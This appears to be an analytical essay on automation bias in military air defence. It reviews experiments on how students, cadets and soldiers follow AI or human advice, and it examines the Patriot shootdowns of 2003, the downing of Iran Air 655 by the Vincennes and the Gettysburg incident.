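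Experience can mislead an operator in the same way. Someone who trains on exercises in which half the tracks are hostile will learn, correctly, that "hostile" labels are right 95 per cent of the time. If they then move to an area where 2 per cent are hostile, the same trust in those labels is far too high, although the aid has not changed. They should still trust its "friendly" labels, which are right 99.9 per cent of the time there.

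Whether the operator should fire on a track with a 28 per cent chance of being hostile depends on how bad each mistake would be. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as letting a hostile one through, the operator should fire only when the chance that the track is hostile is above 80 per cent. If letting a hostile aircraft through is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and a single "hostile" label would be enough.

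A second source of evidence changes the odds considerably. Suppose the operator can make a separate check that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time for both hostile and friendly tracks. Of the 680 tracks labelled hostile, the check will confirm 171 that are hostile and 49 that are friendly, so a confirmed label is right about 78 per cent of the time. If the check contradicts the label, the chance that the track is hostile falls to about 4 per cent. These figures assume that the check and the aid err independently. If both rely on the same faulty radar data, the check will tend to repeat the aid's mistake, so its confirmation will be much weaker evidence.

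## Experiments on military tasks

Researchers have run few experiments on how people use automated advice about weapons and targets, and the early ones used students. In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight, and it foresaw strikes with as many as 128 missiles. If an enemy missile launcher suddenly revealed its position, the controller would have to choose which missile to send. The designers wanted to know whether a computer should recommend one.

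In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 undergraduates, who trained for about an hour and a half and then worked on paper. A printed grid showed which missiles could reach a new target and how long the controller had left to redirect each one. Each student made two decisions, and for one decision the grid also had circles that ranked the three candidate missiles, as a computer would. For half the students, an intelligence report that the computer could not take into account made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

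Students decided significantly faster with the recommendation, but not significantly more accurately. They made more errors when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). In a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision aids, Mary Cummings argued that time pressure can make automation bias worse.

The experiment is weak evidence of bias, because the students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra report to consider. That made their problem harder, and some of them would probably have chosen badly even without the computer. Cummings and Guerlain were still cautious, and in their next prototype the computer found the missiles that could reach the target but did not recommend one.

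In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment on a "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which a commander matches targets that sensors have found with units that can attack them. Eighteen participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it, both by hand and with four kinds of aid. One aid only organised the relevant data, and the other three recommended what to do. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

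When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did by hand. When an aid with 80 per cent reliability was wrong, accuracy fell more if the aid had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the data. With 60 per cent reliability, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong. A recommendation gives people a reason not to examine the data, where they could notice a better option. The result fits the idea that the risk arises when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action, though the sample of 18 people was small.

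### Nine countries and a curve

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) used a far larger sample. In 2022 it surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

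Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The first five real rounds were easier, and the picture always showed enough to identify the aircraft's side.

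In each round, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong, making eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

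People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the adviser was well tested, and less often if they had done well during practice. With an AI adviser, those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed 18 per cent of their answers, and those who had identified none changed more than 25 per cent. People followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but they followed the AI more when the advisers were still being tested.

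Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance on AI varies with a person's background in it, which they scored from 0 to 1 by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to overrate it, and people with a lot to know its limits. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results seemed to fit this expectation. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest background score, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

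The fall at the top is less certain than those figures suggest. The curve comes from a regression in which a background score of *b* changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

This is greatest when *b* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the fitted curve is still rising for most of them. In the raw averages, the peak came at a much lower score, around 0.2. The 16 per cent figure corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the formula gives about 19 per cent, close to where the curve began. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

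A more basic difficulty is that the curve counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it describes reliance on AI but cannot show where reliance becomes excessive. One further analysis separates correct changes from incorrect ones. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with the least AI background were right about half the time when they changed their answer, while those with the most were right nearly 70 per cent of the time. AI background may therefore help people tell good advice from bad.

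The task was also hard for the public. Participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft on average, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and earned a small bonus for completing the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

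In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while it made no significant difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public did not respond significantly to either. (The paper gives the overall rates of switching as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text but 14 and 23 per cent in its tables, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

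Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system actually is, and the researchers made both advisers right half the time. The cadets could not have known that the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so it was sensible of them to take more notice of it. The experiment shows that cadets respond to a claim of reliability, and they might respond just as readily to an exaggerated one.

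The cadets did have more cautious opinions about AI than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while the public leaned towards agreement by 26.6 points. But the cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to think it has many beneficial uses.

### What the percentages count

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. The trial counts show that the rates include both kinds of trial. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 1,592 in the paper. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the paper has 516.

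| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimated) | 18% | 8% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with right advice (estimated) | 90% | 89% |

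Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences between the groups. They estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, close to the estimates in the table.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to accept. The paper defines aversion as rejecting correct advice, but measures it by whether people kept their first answer. If the two groups really rejected about 90 per cent of the correct advice they received, almost nobody was using the AI. More likely, the researchers also counted people whose first answer was already right, and recorded a rejection when they kept it after the AI agreed with them.

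The practice rounds give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time in those rounds. If they did equally well in the main experiment, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the roughly 258 trials in which its advice was correct. The AI would have contradicted a wrong answer in the other 59, and only 30 of the 229 recorded cases of aversion would be real refusals. Cadets would then have refused correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them. The public's first answers were right in 52 per cent of practice rounds, and the same calculation gives 304 refusals in 382 trials, or about 80 per cent.

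The two groups' reported rates of aversion are almost identical, but the real rates could be far apart if people did as well under time pressure as in practice. The paper does not give their accuracy in the timed rounds, so the real rates could also be similar. On the same assumption, the gap in automation bias would widen. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, so cadets would have followed it in about 10 per cent of the trials where it could mislead them, and the public in about 35 per cent.

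### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI may explain the difference. Their regression gives little support to the role of AI teaching, since a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. Being a cadet did predict this, with the odds about 61 per cent lower for cadets, although the margin of error runs from roughly 19 to 81 per cent.

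Cadets may have been better at recognising the aircraft. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has more reason to reject bad advice than someone who is guessing. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so skill could still explain some of the difference. Effort may also have differed, since the director of a course the cadets were taking had asked them to take part.

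The two groups also took the test three years apart, and most of the public took it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to trust an AI's correction. The groups also differed in nationality, because the public came from all nine countries.

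The design leaves out much of what automation bias usually means. Participants had to study the picture and commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator who uses the machine's output in place of their own search skips that step. The step may well make people more resistant to bad advice, in which case the rates would be higher for a system that shows its recommendation first. The test also could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

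Cadets typically took 12 minutes to finish the survey and received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They were not tired, had not spent hours watching a quiet screen, and could not cause a death by answering wrongly.

### Officers' opinions and soldiers' choices

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has studied what more senior officers think. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members generally doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. The Modern War Institute's version of the essay explains that he randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how the military would use it, its results and its oversight, to estimate how much each one affects trust. Technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation all affected trust.

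In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked about strategic decisions instead, surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their trust again depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko has also found that officers can support the adoption of a system without trusting it. These surveys help predict which systems officers will welcome, but they do not show how the same officers would respond to a wrong recommendation. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed its mistakes, which is a reason not to infer officers' behaviour from their survey answers.

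Two recent experiments asked military personnel to make decisions. In one, conducted in 2024 and reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those AI software adds to objects on a screen, and some of those labels were wrong.

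The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves, so they had little reason to rely on the labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Ignoring the labels was not clearly beneficial. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when it was a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person holding the camera. Accurate labels could have helped them avoid this mistake, but did not measurably improve their choices.

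The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

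Yahli Shereshevsky, a specialist in the law of war, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

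The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a computer's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence about whether they approve too many of the computer's targets. Suppose that half of the proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 80 per cent of those proposed by people and 70 per cent of those proposed by software. These officers trust the software less but still approve far too many of its proposals. To measure automation bias or algorithm aversion in the strict sense, an experiment needs cases in which the researchers know whether the recommendation is right and participants have some way to find out.

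### How far this applies to combat operators

These experiments show that military personnel do not defer to a machine merely because it is a machine. Neither the cadets nor the Australian trainees accepted everything that appeared on the screen. Military samples may even be less easily misled than civilians, although the only direct comparison involves cadets who were also better at the task. The experiments therefore do not support the claim that operators will inevitably approve an AI's targets without scrutiny.

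The same experiments cannot establish an error rate for a missile crew or a targeting cell. The 8 per cent figure from West Point does not mean that operators will catch the other 92 per cent of a system's errors. The cadets had an unfamiliar adviser that was wrong half the time, whereas an operator may have used the same system for months without seeing it fail, and complacency seems to develop through that kind of experience. In every easier round, the cadets also had a picture that was clear enough to show the right answer. A radar operator may have only a symbol and a few numbers from the same sensor that caused the computer's error.

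Stress and high stakes could raise or lower the error rate. The Israeli results on collateral damage suggest that operators may check more carefully when they fear killing civilians, but those who fear an incoming missile may have no time to check.

A more informative experiment would have serving operators use a simulator of their own system for a full watch while doing their usual other duties. The simulated system would be right nearly all the time, but would occasionally make a mistake that the operators could detect from information available to them. Because these mistakes have to be rare, each watch would yield only one or two useful observations, so measuring how often operators miss them would require many crews.

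## Patriot and Aegis: errors in automated air defence

Official inquiries into mistaken shootdowns cover much of what the experiments left out, including live weapons, long watches and the fear of being hit. But there are few inquiries, and the investigators knew how each case had ended. Two shootdowns by Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and one by the US Navy cruiser Vincennes in 1988 are among the best documented.

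Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The base-rate problem that makes "95 per cent accurate" misleading therefore applied here too. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile and some 60 batteries operating, even a very low rate of misclassification could eventually produce a false "hostile" label.

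### The Tornado

The Tornado's crew were following the published speeds and heights for returning to their base in Kuwait, and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, got no reply to their identification query, and fired. The Ministry of Defence summary explains how several safeguards had already failed.

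The first was the classification rule. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat in Iraq.

The identification equipment failed too. Coalition aircraft could answer a query in encrypted Mode 4 or unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. Nobody had loaded the battery's Mode 1 codes, possibly because its communications were poor, so it could not use that mode. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but a power failure might also have stopped the Tornado from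 replying in Mode 1.

The battery also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still in transit. The board thought that with this picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. The planners of the return routes had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

That left the crew's own judgement, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their practice had covered generic threats more than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they could not know that, and waiting for a real anti-radiation missile to change course could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central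 Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing and credits the pilot with averting disaster. It is less clear whether the battery had misidentified the F-16 as a threat or was only tracking it. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source than the official inquiries, reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, which would have left nobody at the console to stop a launch.

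After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any engagement. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and lead writer of its primer on automation, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of what had gone wrong.

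On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

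The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it, which makes this a mode error. Two interceptors destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to a copy of an NBC News report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, but the investigators' public summary gave no details.

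The accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. The seeker detected no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

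In either version, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because two radars of the same type running the same software can make the same mistake, and interference can affect both. The operators treated the two reports as independent evidence.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to cancel the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, and Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

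### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to fight, the computer did nearly everything else. That suited a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and tracks are harder to classify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement without taking over completely.

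Early studies, including some of Hawley's, found Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. This changed with ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was very confident in it afterwards. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

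In 1992 Hawley wrote the first draft of his primer, in which he warned that people monitor automation badly and described what might result. By his own account, a senior warrant officer on the team investigating the 2003 shootdowns later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". No one could have predicted a faulty transponder or a mistaken order from that warning, but it does show that the Army could have known about the risk to its crews eleven years before the shootdowns.

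The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to make crews vigilant after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. An Army board criticised training based on "rote drills", in which crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly. A crew trained this way can follow the correct procedure for a missile and still shoot down an aircraft.

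The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about operators, but put two other problems first. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence network also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board's third criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

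It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine ballistic missiles destroyed and the ninth probably destroyed. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties, but two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and this second rate is more relevant to a crew about to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened.

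The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system whose long-range radar and computers can track many objects at once and guide missiles to them. Its radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. US ships in the Gulf had orders to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had examined it.

A sailor then queried the airliner's identification equipment. The airliner was replying in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft used. But the sailor also received one reply in Mode II, which the airliner was not equipped to send, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had to set the distance from which the query equipment accepted replies, and this setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The sailor had set it to the area of the airfield. The Mode II reply may well have come from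 a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far.

The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label in the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the identification. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. US ships' warnings at the time did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, so even if the airliner's pilots heard a warning, they might not have known it was for them.

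The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to bring another to bear. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held back because it was emitting none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending and gaining speed. Rogers fired when it was about nine miles away.

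### What the displays showed

The airliner had climbed steadily from take-off and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. The petty officer who reported a descent had a console that displayed the altitude as a number, which the tapes show was rising. Three other crew members supported the report, though perhaps not independently. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same information on his console but passed on the report without checking it. Rogers was looking at a large screen that could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its altitude in real time.

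The first public account followed the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out when the investigation appeared.

Some writers cite the Vincennes as a case of over-trust in a machine. In the 2026 West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of the opposite, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They cite the 2024 case studies, of which Lauren Kahn was also the first author, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

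The investigation does not support the claim about identity. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as "capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked", and that identification remained a matter for human judgement. The aircraft's label was first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Aegis showed that the aircraft was replying in Mode III, but Iranian military aircraft also used that mode.

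The claim is more accurate about altitude, where Aegis had the right figure and the crew reported the wrong trend. But there is little evidence that anyone considered the figure and decided against it, as algorithm aversion would require. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, preferred to explain the error as "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected or misread whatever did not fit.

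The way the "F-14" label spread gives some support to the over-trust reading. A person had supplied the label based on one stray signal, but once it was in the system, others treated it as established. However, the officer who advised Rogers described trusting people. He had worked with the sailors who reported the descent and said he "had no reason to doubt them". The record best supports a third reading, in which the crew trusted one another's reports over accurate data on their own consoles.

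Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe pointed out that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He argued that correcting the "F-14" label would not have saved the airliner either, since Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him and ignoring his warnings. If Crowe was right, the order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy mattered more than either mistake.

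### How much automation bias explains

Each case had several causes, and most of them would have been there with any crew.

| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | False or mistaken ballistic-missile track | All tracks from Iran assumed hostile |
| Identification equipment | Aircraft's equipment faulty; Mode 1 codes not loaded | Mode 4 unreliable throughout the war; its role here is unclear | Query equipment listening at the wrong distance |
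| Isolation | Radio relay through another battery | Units in contact, but they reinforced one another's mistake | One VHF radio, kept on the distress frequency; retuning could take an hour |
| Training and experience | Taught to fire early and trust the system | Director unaware of the mode, or forgot it | Less experienced officer supervising the air tracks |
| Stress | About a minute to decide, with the crew as the apparent target | Seconds between reports, with one battery as the apparent target | Gun battle under way; under five minutes to decide |
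| Doctrine | Self-defence rules allowed firing | Automatic mode, with launchers on standby | Orders not to "absorb a first attack" |

Writers attribute the Tornado shootdown to automation bias more often than any other case. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, contrasts the Patriot crew with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's warning of American missiles. Coco argues that the crew could have overridden the system but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training. The Ministry of Defence called them fully trained, while a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced. Both may be true, since a soldier can complete training and still have little experience.

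The case does not fit the definition of a commission error well, because the Tornado's lack of an identification reply was consistent with the computer's label and the crew had no wider air picture to contradict it. The crew could still have reasoned that nearly everything above them was friendly, or waited to see whether the track changed, so automation bias may have played some part. But the board of inquiry found that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, however much the crew trusted Patriot.

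In an MIT thesis, Scott McCarthy analyses the same accident using the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which looks for failures of control across a whole organisation. This approach suits the evidence better than an analysis of the crew's errors, because people far from the battery had set the criteria, planned the routes and decided what to teach. The crew's trust in the system was not a lapse, because the Army had trained its crews to trust it.

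Automation bias explains less of the F/A-18 case. The operators accepted a false track, which a second battery appeared to confirm. But the director meant the order to prepare the system without yet firing. The director did not realise that the standby rule, which commanders had introduced as a precaution, made "ready" the last human step before launch. A more sceptical director who misunderstood the mode could have given the same order.

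Automation bias explains very little of the Vincennes shootdown. The crew made most of their errors because they expected an attack, trusted their colleagues and had little time. *Meaning-less Human Control* groups the downing of the airliner with the Patriot shootdowns as problems of interaction between people and machines. That description is broad enough to fit all three incidents, but they would need different remedies. For instance, teaching the Vincennes crew to doubt Aegis would have given them even less reason to check the altitude on their consoles.

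### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

In their 2024 case studies, Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis to show how an organisation can create or reduce automation bias. Both systems can identify and fire at a track without human input, though a person can halt the engagement. They can also identify threats and leave the crew to engage them.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and its training stressed speed and trust in the system. Kahn and colleagues quote Hawley's words that the operators showed "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". They add that some of the 2003 engagements took place in semi-automatic mode, with a person confirming the system's misidentification. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

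The Navy tended to rely on its sailors more than on automation. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification equipment may not be working properly and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But it also tells crews that if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply, they must assume the contact is an enemy. Under that rule, distrusting the equipment does not make a crew less likely to fire.

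The comparison supports the claim that two services can use similar technology very differently, but it is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The Navy's manual was written after the Vincennes shootdown, whereas the Army's guidance was written before the Army's own shootdowns. There are also no figures for how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system has tracked without firing, which would be needed to compare error rates.

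An Aegis crew can switch on separate rules, called doctrines, for querying aircraft, assigning identities, removing false tracks and flagging threats. Only one other doctrine, Auto-Special, lets the system fire without human action. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Some of the apparent difference between the services may therefore come from what crews can do with each system.

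### What changed afterwards

Crowe recommended that the Navy redesign the Aegis displays so that captains could pick out crucial information. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that treated all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies, and suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews. The Pentagon also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These changes addressed specific documented failures, but showing the altitude trend would not have corrected the "F-14" label.

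The most immediate change to Patriot came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to engage, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to stop. The absence of further shootdowns therefore does not show whether crews had become better at identifying aircraft. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

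The Army also accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It increased oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question why the system had classified a track as it had. In Britain, the officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended checking each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and installing a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. These measures would have told the Tornado's crew that they needed the procedures for flying without the equipment.

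Hawley gives the only direct evidence of how the retrained Patriot crews perform. In operational tests of new Patriot software, they still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when a test departed from its script into situations they had not practised. The content of their training had changed, but it was not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley gives no error rates, so the crews may have improved without his account showing it.

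In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s flying from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The ship also targeted a third but did not fire. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that an investigation found the captain had "low situational awareness" and blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

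The Gettysburg had rejoined operations only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did not challenge one another firmly enough, and that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators also found faults in the ship's friend-or-foe equipment, according to Militarnyi. Task & Purpose reports that physical and psychological factors may have impaired the watch team's understanding.

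These causes are more like those of the earlier cases than like over-trust in Aegis. As in Kuwait, the identification equipment was faulty and the crew had incomplete information about friendly flights. As on the Vincennes, the captain depended on a team whose members did not correct one another. The Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent the shootdown, although a single case is not enough to judge how many others its training and procedures have prevented.

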